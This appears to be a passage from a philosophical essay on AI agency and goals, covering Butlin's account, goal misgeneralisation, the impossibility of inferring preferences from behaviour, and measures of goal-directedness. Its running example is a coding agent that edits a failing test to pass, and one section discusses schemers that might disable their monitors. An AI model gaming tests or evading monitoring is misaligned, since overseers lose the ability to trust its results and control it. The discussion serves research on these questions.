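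The two conditions have to work together. A robot with a programmed route through a maze takes each step to make the next one possible, but it learned none of them. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best learns from reward, but its choices never change its situation, so it can't learn to create later opportunities. But the learning process needn't represent consequences explicitly. Monte Carlo control, for example, averages the total reward that followed each action over many games. Butlin counts systems trained this way as agents because an action's consequences still affect the average.

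To explain why an agent is subject to a standard, Butlin describes a kind of process that he thinks generates norms. The process has five elements: an entity with features that can persist or change, an environment, inputs from the environment to the entity, outputs that affect the environment, and feedback that determines which features persist. In natural selection, the entity is a population, the features are traits, and the feedback is the number of offspring. In machine learning, the entity is a single system and the features are its weights or dispositions. When such a process stabilises a feature because of an effect the feature has, producing that effect becomes the feature's function.

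Training gives a system a goal only if the feedback includes both the next input and the reward, the system uses stored information about how these relate to its outputs, and the rules for changing the system make greater reward more likely in most environments. An output's contribution to reward over a whole episode can then explain why the system produced it. The goal belongs to the whole system because the whole system plays the episode. For example, a unit that detects keys can have a function, while the player that contains it has the goal of a high score. The X-ray network, which learned from labelled pictures, has no goal, although its parts have functions.

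This notion of a goal is less demanding than the one animal behaviour researchers use. Butlin says he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind, or to act from a representation of a goal rather than from habit. A rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit can still have a goal in his sense.

### A copy that plays the same game

Suppose engineers record what the trained player does in every situation, then use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The correct label for the opening screen, for example, is "take the key". After training, the copy makes every move the original makes, but Butlin holds that only the original is an agent.

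Butlin's explanation for this verdict is that the copy's learning was insensitive to the instrumental value of its moves. The copy would have learned to walk into a wall just as readily if the labels had specified that move, whereas the original learned to take keys because keys led to chests. Dretske's conditions can't explain the verdict, since the copy learned its responses too. The instrumental value of the original's moves isn't enough to explain it either, because the copy's moves have the same value, which is why they were in the training data.

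Butlin argues that a test based on the reasoning behind each move, rather than on the system's history, would have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from the Atari player, because neither does much reasoning when it chooses. Since his own account depends on history, he accepts that Swampman, the accidental duplicate of a person, would not be an agent at first. He also accepts that a reinforcement learner remains an agent after its engineers stop training it, because its past learning still explains what it does.

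The distinction doesn't help predict behavior, because the two networks do the same thing in every situation, but it affects which standard applies to a mistake. If a fault makes both networks walk past the key, the original has fallen short of its goal of earning reward, while the copy has only failed in its function of matching its labels. Developers face a version of this case whenever they train a small language model to imitate a larger one that learned by reinforcement.

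### Language models and long tasks

In 2022 Butlin applied the same reasoning to pretrained language models such as GPT-3 and concluded that they weren't agents. In pretraining, a model predicts the next word of an existing text, and an algorithm corrects it using the actual word. The model's guess has no influence on the text that follows. When people use the model to write, however, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. An ability to choose words for what they make possible later would then be useful, but the model had no opportunity to learn it from consequences during pretraining.

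Developers had already begun to add reinforcement learning, using people's ratings of a model's answers as the reward. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides, summarises Butlin's verdicts from a later paper. Chatbots without this fine-tuning are borderline cases, because they may learn systematically from their prompts. Chatbots with it qualify, with the reservation that the training rewarded replies to single prompts rather than whole conversations. Agents with a memory, a list of goals and a routine for reflecting on their experience also qualify. The clearest cases are agents built to evaluate their own attempts and learn from them.

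OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained for long-running tasks, and notes that such models may act for hours, days or even weeks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their environment, but this one often kept trying. One would expect such persistence from a system with a goal. By Butlin's criteria, however, persistence isn't sufficient for having a goal, because a copy trained by supervised learning would be equally persistent. Whether the model meets the criteria depends partly on how it was trained, and OpenAI doesn't name the training method.

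If developers reward a coding agent for the result of a whole run, the agent clearly meets the criteria. Reading an error log earns no reward itself, but the log becomes part of the agent's next input and makes a repair possible, so a reward at the end can strengthen the habit of reading logs. This is the same pattern as in the example of the key and the chest, extended over hundreds of steps. If the developers instead train the agent only to reproduce records of human programmers at work, then, like the copy, it has no goal of its own in this sense.

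One common method combines the two and is harder to classify. Developers have the model attempt a task ten times, keep the successful attempts, and train the model to reproduce them. Each round of training is supervised, and the consequences of an action affect only which data are used for training. That was Butlin's reason for denying that the copy is an agent. Over many rounds, however, the procedure strengthens whatever leads the model to succeed, much as Monte Carlo control does. A defender of his account could say that the data here come from the model's own outputs and their consequences, so the relevant learning process is the repeated cycle. That seems the better reading, but it makes agency depend on where we draw the boundary of a learning process.

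Even an agent that meets the criteria may not want anything in the ordinary sense. According to the slides, Butlin rejects the claim that existing language agents probably have desires. He appeals to the philosopher Warren Quinn's imaginary man, who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds but sees no value in doing so. A state that, like this man's, merely steers behaviour towards an outcome seems to be less than a desire.

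### The frog and the coin

Knowing that training gave a system a goal doesn't settle which goal. Historical theories of content face the same problem with the frog, which snaps at flies and debris alike. Where frogs evolved, enough of the small dark things moving past them were flies that snapping at them kept frogs fed. Natural selection therefore favoured a mechanism that catches flies, catches food and catches small dark things. A frog that swallows a lead pellet flicked past it by an experimenter has made a mistake if its target was food, but not if its target was any small dark thing.

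Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander agree about the frog's history but give different answers. Millikan's answer is food, because food made the snapping useful. Neander's answer is something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system evolved to respond to that. The history includes both facts, so choosing between the answers requires a further principle.

An early experiment produced the same ambiguity in a machine. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally still ran skilfully to the end of the level instead of going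 to the coin.

The agent still picked up many coins because they lay in its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned in training to avoid monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent undergoes it when it earns little of the reward its designers intended in a new environment, yet still acts capably and appears to optimise something else. Their formal test compares two probabilities for the agent's course of behaviour, τ:

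p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The test compares two probabilities of a system's behaviour. The first is the probability of that behaviour if the system is optimising some reward function, averaged over the candidate functions. The second is its probability if the system is just following some policy without optimising anything, averaged over the candidate policies. An agent that blunders into walls fails the test because its behaviour gives little sign of optimisation.

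In these terms, the CoinRun agent's "behavioural objective" is to move right, and it succeeds. Butlin's account suggests instead that, by the standard its training set, the agent does badly when it runs past a coin, because the training promoted reward and reward came from coins. Both verdicts can be correct, because they use "goal" for different things. For Butlin, a goal is a standard that comes from the agent's history, while the behavioural objective is a hypothesis about how the agent will act when conditions change. The historical standard is little help in predicting where the agent will run next, but it gives a reason to call running past a coin an error, which the behavioural objective does not.

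Sometimes the reward history doesn't even supply a clear standard. The same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The rewards it had received fitted "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" equally well, so the paper calls the choice a misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines, and that depends on what its designers intended.

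More varied training can remove a particular ambiguity about what an agent pursues. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's pursuit of it. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But developers can't vary everything, and when two features always occur together in training, it remains unclear which one the agent pursues.

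Instrumental learning adds another ambiguity, because an agent may still favor an action that helped it earn reward in training after the action stops helping. Langosco and colleagues built mazes in which agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Collecting the extra keys took time and earned no reward, but it is what an agent with the goal of gathering keys would do.

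### Three motives for the same behaviour

Candidates for a language-model agent's goal include the reward itself and ends far outside the task. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris use their behavioural selection model to try to predict which motivations training will favour. They look for "cognitive patterns" inside an AI model that lead to actions that cause those same patterns to persist and have influence after training. A follow-up post by one of them, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, distinguishes three prominent candidates. Fitness-seekers aim at reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Schemers aim at some long-term goal of almost any kind and do well in training because this will give them power later. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as making tests pass and flattering the user.

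At their best, all three behave identically in training. Each would change 108 to 107 in the tax program's test if training rewarded that. They behave differently in deployment, where a schemer might disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge probably wouldn't pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training. The post warns against treating frequent reward hacking as evidence of a single coherent desire for reward, since a kludge would also hack rewards frequently.

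If training produced a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge under the same rewards, Butlin's historical criteria would give all three the goal of reward. That fairly describes what their training promoted, but a developer needs to know how the three differ. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that telling such systems apart requires evidence from situations unlike those in training. It adds that training can improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its motivations.

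The follow-up post acknowledges that the selection model leaves out what a system might come to want by reflecting, which the author thinks could be the dominant influence on its motivations. The model also leaves out cultural processes among AI systems, which could change their motivations after training, as culture has changed people's.

### Does learning need a function of its own?

Butlin's account explains goals by rewards, inputs and changes to a system, which an engineer can describe without making normative judgments, so it seems to offer a reduction. But its second condition requires that the learning process "functions to promote" some form of feedback, which could mean either that the process merely tends to increase the feedback or that it is supposed to.

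A programming error shows the difference between two readings of "functions to promote". Suppose someone types a minus sign in front of the reward in the key-and-chest game. The first time the player opens the chest, the prediction error is −10 and the estimate falls to −5. From then on the player prefers any harmless alternative and becomes very reliable at leaving chests shut. If "functions to promote" describes only a tendency, this learning process promotes low scores, and the player has the goal of avoiding chests and achieves it. If the phrase describes what the process is supposed to do, the process has malfunctioned, and one can still say that the player is failing at what it was meant to learn.

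Butlin leans towards the second reading when he remarks that "forms of learning themselves have functions", which come from natural selection or design. He presents this as a reason to be more confident in attributing norms to learning systems, and the rest of his argument might hold without it. On this reading, though, he explains goals by functions, and whether that is a reduction depends on the theory of function. For an animal, natural selection could supply the function of learning, so the reduction is as good as the selected-effects theory. For an AI agent, the function of the learning algorithm comes from the engineers who wrote it to raise a score, and their intentions already involve a standard. The engineers needn't have foreseen or intended anything about keys, so the player's goal isn't simply theirs, but it depends on a purpose they gave the algorithm.

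The first reading avoids this dependence and usefully describes the faulty player, which will in fact stay away from chests. But it is hard to explain on this reading why the direction in which a process pushes a system should be a standard for that system. Butlin's five elements help because they exclude cases such as a river deepening its bed, which involves no feedback that works like reward. They don't explain why a player that wanders back to the chest has made a mistake, rather than done something its training made unlikely.

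## Can goals be inferred from behaviour without assuming a standard of rationality?

Inferring a system's goal from its behaviour requires an assumption about how well the system pursues its goals. This is a problem for a simpler descriptive account, on which a system's goal is whatever its behaviour shows it to be pursuing. That account fits how goals are usually attributed. Most people who attribute goals know nothing about the training or evolution behind them, and work them out by watching what a person, an animal or a program does. The programmer whose test now contains 107 can do the same by reading the agent's log.

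### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as when a cook foresees what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But the design stance fails when the clock can't work as designed, and predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium, for example, requires the physical stance.

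The intentional stance is useful when even a system's design is too complicated to follow. The observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever furthers those desires, given those beliefs. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards as needed. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation, such as a lie someone told the agent.

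Considering what a system ought to do narrows down what we can expect it to do. A typical chess position has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. Someone who assumes that a chess computer wants to win can ignore the rest without knowing anything about its circuits. Similarly, someone who assumes that the coding agent wants its tests to pass can predict that it will run the test again after editing it and deal with any other test that fails.

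The intentional stance seems to apply to almost anything. Dennett considers describing the lectern in his lecture room as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but he rejects the description because it adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would stay there, and we chose the belief and desire to fit.

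### The pattern and nothing deeper

Dennett holds that any system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by taking the intentional stance. People can choose whether to take the stance, but whether its predictions come true is an objective question, so goals aren't a matter of taste.

Dennett defends this with a story about Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street by tracking particles. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone. But if they don't think of him as wanting shares, they miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. He holds that this pattern is really there, although one can see it only from the intentional stance.

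However, the pattern has gaps. When people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, two interpretations may predict their behaviour equally well, and Dennett thinks there is then no fact about which is correct. He gives an example in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990). As an inexperienced baseball umpire, he once jerked his thumb up to signal "out" while shouting "safe". When the players asked which he had meant, he couldn't say. He decided the shout should count because he was better at speaking than at hand signals, but anyone else could have reached that verdict on the same grounds.

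Dennett treats robots in the same way. If a robot does something ambiguous, we can ask what it ought to have meant, and if that fails we can ask its designers. But their answer may be out of date, because the robot may have changed in response to its surroundings. He concludes that "What is it for?" doesn't always have one right answer.

If this is correct, we can't first identify a system's goals and then measure how rational it is, because identifying the goals already requires assuming a good deal of rationality. One might still hope that an observer with enough skill and data could work out both at once.

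### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this hope fails. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes how someone acts and tries to infer the reward that the person is acting for. A policy, π, states what the person does in every situation. They explain it by two things. One is a reward function, R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The other is a planner, p, which takes a reward function and turns it into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and stupidity. A pair explains the policy if

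p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add no information. They then show that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. They prove this with the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

Suppose the coding agent can edit the failing test, repair the program or ask for help, and it edits the test. Three "degenerate" pairs fit this behaviour.

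| Explanation | Reward for editing | Reward for repairing | Reward for asking | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 | 0 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 | 0 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | Edits, whatever the rewards are |

The same method works in every other situation. The maximiser's reward is 1 for whatever the agent does there and 0 for anything else. The minimiser's reward is -1 for what the agent does and 0 for anything else. The three explanations then fit everything the agent ever does, but none of them helps the programmer understand it.

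A sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. An agent that wants tests to pass and is good at making them pass behaves identically, in every situation, to one that wants tests to fail and always chooses the action that serves this aim worst. If −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R).

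This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the inferred reward, because helping the first agent would mean thwarting the second. A helper's regret is the gap between the reward it obtains and the most it could have obtained. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible for at least one reward function that fits the observations.

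### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether preferring simplicity would exclude the degenerate pairs. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Running a pair's planner on its reward function computes the policy that the pair explains. This takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the degenerate pairs can also be made from the policy with very little extra code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The mirror image of a sensible pair is also about as simple as the original, because it adds only two minus signs.

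"It wants tests to pass" isn't necessarily a simpler explanation than a fixed rule covering thousands of situations. It is shorter than a list of everything the agent does, but a fixed rule doesn't have to be a list. Suppose the shortest description of the agent's behaviour is "find the easiest change that makes the tests pass and make it". The fixed-rule explanation can use that same description as its rule, with all the rewards set to zero.

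Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reasonable explanation of human behaviour is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this effect as a bias has to account for the difference, while a degenerate explanation doesn't separate biases from preferences. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, which would probably solve the original problem.

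The rest of the argument depends on the choice of programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name and every other pair takes pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express simple operations briefly, which seems fair, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Adding the program's running time to the measure of complexity doesn't remove the problem either.

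### Which observations separate the explanations?

Three explanations of the edited test are worth taking seriously. The agent may be competent and want a passing result. It may want working code but be incompetent. Or it may be competent and obedient but have read "make the failing test pass" as permission to change the test. Each explanation leads to different expectations about the agent's behaviour if the programmer changed the task. A programmer wouldn't consider the possibility that the agent wants tests to fail but always acts against its own goals.

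| Change to the task | Competent, wants a pass | Incompetent, wants working code | Obedient, read the instruction broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid edits to the test | Makes the program return 108 for that one price | Tries to repair the calculation and may fail | Repairs the calculation |
| Explain how to correct the calculation | Does whichever is easier | Repairs the calculation | May do either |
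| Remove the test and ask for the right tax | Has no reason to make an effort | Tries to repair the calculation and may fail | Repairs the calculation |

Under the strictest instructions in *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 almost stopped taking shortcuts on the simpler problems, while o3 often still took them. A broad reading of the instructions therefore explains GPT-5's shortcuts better than o3's. However, GPT-5's results would also fit an agent that wants to pass the tests but obeys explicit orders.

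But every cell in the table assumes something about how each kind of agent would go wrong. Suppose the programmer forbids edits to the test and the agent makes the program return 108 for that one price. Someone could still say that the agent wants working code and mistakenly thinks this is how to get it. If the programmer then tries a second price and the agent adds another special case, they could say that it was more confused than it first appeared. If this continues, we end up describing an agent that wants working code but, in every situation, does what a skilled agent would do to get a passing result. No observation of behaviour could distinguish this agent from a skilled one that wants a passing result.

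Most people would abandon the incompetence explanation long before that. They expect confusion to have causes and limits, and it would be strange for an agent to be confused about programming only when its confusion helps it pass. This is a good reason to abandon the explanation, but it relies on a view of what incompetence is like that doesn't come from the agent's behaviour alone.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the theorem, compares the problem with physics. If general relativity and a rival theory make all the same predictions, no data can distinguish them, but it doesn't matter which one we use to predict. The choice between two accounts of an agent's goals, however, can matter even when their predictions agree. A developer who thinks the agent is incompetent may give it more of the same training, which could make it better at fooling tests if it actually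 wants to pass them.

### Every policy maximises some utility function

A reward function like that of the perfect maximiser in the first table can be written for any policy, even that of an agent that deletes files on Tuesdays and writes poetry on Wednesdays. So every policy maximises some utility function (an assignment of numbers to outcomes), provided that "outcomes" can include the agent's own actions. A simpler example is the function that gives every outcome 0, which every policy maximises because no policy can score higher.

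It follows that the claim "this agent maximises utility" is uninformative until we restrict the utility functions it might be maximising. Without a restriction, the claim is as empty as the lectern's desire to stay where it is. Suppose that utility can depend only on whether the tests pass at the end, and that the agent isn't indifferent. Then a utility-maximising agent must either prefer that they pass or prefer that they fail. The claim is now informative because it would be false of some agents, such as one that could just as easily produce either result and sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other.

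To choose the restriction, we again need a view about what agents care about. Economists and philosophers often illustrate irrationality with a "money pump", in which a man pays to exchange A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and ends up where he started with less money. A comment under the post *Normative assumptions* points out that this could be rational if he enjoys making the choices, since he is then paying for entertainment. To call it a mistake, we have to assume that people don't care about that kind of enjoyment.

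The post describes rationality as mainly "a theory about what doesn't matter", and compares three ways of getting someone to offer more for a product. In the first, they hear a high but irrelevant number. In the second, the seller compliments them. In the third, the seller compliments them and the exchange is broadcast to the world. The post classes the first as a bias, the second as somewhere in between, and the third as perfectly rational. The person offers more in all three cases, so the different judgements come from our ideas about what is worth responding to.

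### Would more varied data help?

Dennett accepts that radically different interpretations are possible in principle but thinks they make almost no practical difference for systems as complex as people. He cites John McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking, where a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions.

The comparison is good, but the codebreaker assumes that a solution has to produce sensible language. If gibberish were acceptable, a message of any length could have any number of solutions. Besides, McCarthy's point concerns unrelated solutions. An explanation and its mirror image are closely related, and more data will fit both equally well.

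More data do help once we assume something about the planner. If we assume that an agent acts optimally, we can determine its reward function by watching it in enough different environments, apart from differences of scale that don't affect its preferences. Many researchers make the weaker assumption that people choose better actions more often but make random errors. This can fail when the errors are systematic, because someone who keeps making the same mistake will seem to want its result. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions about planners and rewards, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

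### Would it help to look inside?

The theorem concerns only what an agent does, so two agents with the same policy could still differ internally. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a hand that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She might want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that she will lose.

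If Alice were a computer program, her code might settle the matter. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The code helps only if the variable called "chance of winning" does represent the chance of winning. Nobody labels the internal states of a trained network, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. Dennett argues similarly that if we found a sentence in someone's brain stating their intention, we would still have to interpret that sentence.

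This reply still has some force. If researchers find that the coding agent compares possible edits by how likely they are to make the test pass, they have good evidence against a simple stored response. It is harder to rule out that the agent has the opposite goal and pursues it badly. Suppose the agent scores each possible edit, with −1 for a passing test and 0 for a failing one, and then chooses the lowest score. Any engineer would conclude that low scores mark what the agent wants, not that it wants the test to fail and keeps choosing the wrong edits. She would surely be right, but she would be assuming that a system's way of choosing generally serves its goals, and examining the system's internals was supposed to make that kind of assumption unnecessary.

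### Could a language model supply the assumptions?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. In 1997 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue, and it would be ridiculous to suggest that he was trying to lose and won by mistake.

Armstrong agreed about Kasparov but replied that he himself had sometimes tried to lose to his young daughter without making it obvious, and had failed because she missed the move he had left open for her. We interpret the two games differently because we know what a championship is and what parents are like, and an AI system doesn't get that knowledge from the moves.

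Armstrong then proposed that language models could supply it, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing about what people want and why they fail. When he described Kasparov playing for a large sum of money, GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. When he changed the opponent to Kasparov's daughter, it answered that Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging her. These were a few informal trials with easy cases. Armstrong also warned that a model that uses terms such as "human flourishing" well in text may not apply them to the world as people would.

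The proposal offers a practical way around the theorem without refuting it, because the model draws on assumptions that people already share. Armstrong and Mindermann had inferred that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. AI agents pose an additional difficulty. A language model that explains why a coding agent edited a test will probably rely on what people have written about human programmers, and an agent with a different training history may not fail in the ways people do.

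Asking the agent would not avoid the problem. *Normative assumptions* mentions regret as one source of evidence, since someone who says "I shouldn't have done that" is distinguishing their goal from their action. But we have to assume the regret is accurate. Similarly, if we train a system to detect false statements using labelled lies, we depend on the people who labelled them.

### Does the theorem make rationality irreducible?

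Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's principle that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. The comparison is loose, because what a person wants seems to be a fact about that person, not about what ought to happen. An observer applies a standard of rationality when deciding which of the person's actions were mistakes.

The theorem shows that we can't determine an agent's goal from its behaviour, even if we know all of its behaviour and prefer simple explanations. We also have to assume something about how rational the agent is. Rationality might still be reducible to descriptive facts. Similarly, a photograph of a boat on an empty sea may not show whether the boat is small and near or large and far away, so we have to assume a distance to work out its size, but size is still an ordinary physical property.

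The missing assumption about an agent could also be descriptive. It might be that a certain kind of training usually produces a certain kind of error, which researchers could check by studying other agents. Or it might come from the selected-effects theory of function, on which the agent's planner is whatever mechanism training kept because it led to rewarded outcomes, and a mistake is a case in which the mechanism fails to produce such outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't rule this out, because it leaves out the agent's history. Someone who believes, as Donald Davidson did, that no descriptive account could replace the standard of rationality needs a separate argument.

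For the edited test, the assumption about rationality can be quite modest. It can be that an agent which can do a task, and wants to, will usually do it. The programmer can ask the agent, in a fresh session, to calculate the tax on the same price and to say whether 108 is the right answer. Under that assumption, if the agent succeeds at both, incompetence becomes a poor explanation of the edit.

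## What do formal measures of goal-directedness measure?

Researchers have tried to put informal assumptions about agents into formulas, such as the assumption that an agent will usually do a task if it can and wants to. They specify how an agent with a certain goal would probably act, then calculate how well a system's actual behaviour fits. Most of these measures draw on Dennett's intentional stance. Each depends on both the system's behaviour and choices the researcher made beforehand, so it isn't obvious how much of the result is due to the system.

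### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, imagine a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with a piece of cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and moves towards it 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores how goal-directed this behaviour is by how well we can predict it if we suppose that the mouse optimises a given utility function. Here the utility function assigns 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.

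To get predictions from this supposition, they need a model of how a mouse with that utility function would behave. A model that assumed perfect choice would fail completely the first time the mouse slipped, so they allow for every level of competence. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the behaviour with the most entropy is a way to assume nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. For a single choice, the model gives option d in situation s the probability

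P(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

where U is the expected utility of an option and the sum runs over all the options d′. The "rationality parameter" β sets the level of competence. At β = 0 the model mouse moves at random, and as β rises it goes to the cheese more and more reliably. A negative β describes a mouse that tends to avoid the cheese.

The next step is to find the β that predicts the real mouse best. For the 80% mouse it is ln 2, or about 0.69. Then exp(β) is 2 and exp(−β) is ½, so the model expects a move towards the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The accuracy of the prediction is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the mouse did:

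0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A prediction that gives both moves equal probability scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. MEG is the improvement over this baseline, here 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has an MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

The general formula covers any number of decisions:

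MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ ( log π*(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, D. Pa is the information available at each decision and n is the number of options. E<sub>π</sub> is an average over what the system does under its own policy, π. The maximum is over the model policies, π*, which for the mouse means over values of β.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence. If the mouse reaches the cheese in eight trials out of ten, this record is about seven times as probable under the model that gives it an 80% chance in each trial as under random movement. A perfect record is 1,024 times as probable under the best model as under random movement. More decisions can provide more evidence, so the maximum score rises with the number of decisions. A score of 0.69 is the maximum for one choice between two options but a tenth of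 the maximum for ten such choices.

Fitting β also keeps the score from depending on the scale of the utilities. Writing the value of cheese as 2 instead of 1 doesn't change what an agent wants, but an older method without a fitted β predicts the perfect mouse better with the larger number. In MEG, β halves when the utilities double, so the score stays the same.

The score also stays the same when we multiply the utilities by −1, because β can change sign. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69, just like one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because either pattern is unlikely to arise by chance. They also mention a signed version of the score, which is negative when a system does worse than random behaviour.

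### The same behaviour with other targets

A mouse that always turns right, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time. A utility function based on getting the cheese predicts its moves no better than chance at any value of β, so its MEG with respect to the cheese is 0. If the researcher instead chooses the side on which the mouse ends up as the target, the same mouse scores 0.69. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable in both cases, but only the utility function based on the side predicts it.

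MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if we allow any utility function over a system's actions, a system that never acts at random gets the maximum score with respect to those actions. This is the familiar result that every policy maximises some utility function. They avoid it by letting the researcher leave the actions out of the target, so that utility can depend on the cheese but not on the direction of the move. For the same reason, they think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. Conversely, a system's score may be misleadingly low if it pursues something that nobody thought to include in the target.

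They also prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards anything it has no influence on, and that their measure can't always distinguish means from ends. Suppose a coding agent can affect its developer's income only by affecting whether the tests pass. Its score for the test results will then be at least as high as its score for the income. An agent with a high score for passing tests could therefore be interested in passing them for their own sake or in something that passing them leads to.

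### Searching for an unknown goal

Researchers often don't know which utility function to try, so they specify a class of functions, and the MEG is the highest score any function in the class achieves. If utility can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three candidates: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers missing it, or doesn't care. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it step by step to improve the predictions. This search can miss the best function, so its result is a lower limit on the MEG.

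They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns in which an agent tries to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. An agent that departed from the best policy on 10% of its moves scored 2.4 with respect to the environment's actual reward and 26.1 with respect to the best utility function that the search found. At 50% random moves, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9.

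In a second experiment they used only optimal policies but enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, which makes doing well weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score from the search hardly changed (34.3 to 35.4). The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did. The search therefore found a narrower goal than the one the policy was built to achieve. With a single goal square, the search also failed to find the highest-scoring utility function, since the actual reward scored higher than anything it found.

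### Three other proposals

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of a system. As an "agent", it pursues one of a list of goals and usually takes the best action. As a "device", it only reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move. The paper gives the two descriptions equal prior probability, then uses Bayes' rule to update on the path a triangle takes through a grid. The possible goals are four coloured balloons on the grid. A triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was an agent at odds of about 940 to 1, and one that ran in circles was almost certainly a device. One that turned whenever it met a wall was also classed as a device. Avoiding walls wasn't on the list of goals, so the calculation couldn't have favoured that explanation, though the paper remarks that people may be tempted by it. Another triangle set off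 for one balloon and then changed course for a second. The calculation classed it as an agent if the model allowed agents to change their goals, and favoured the device description if it didn't.

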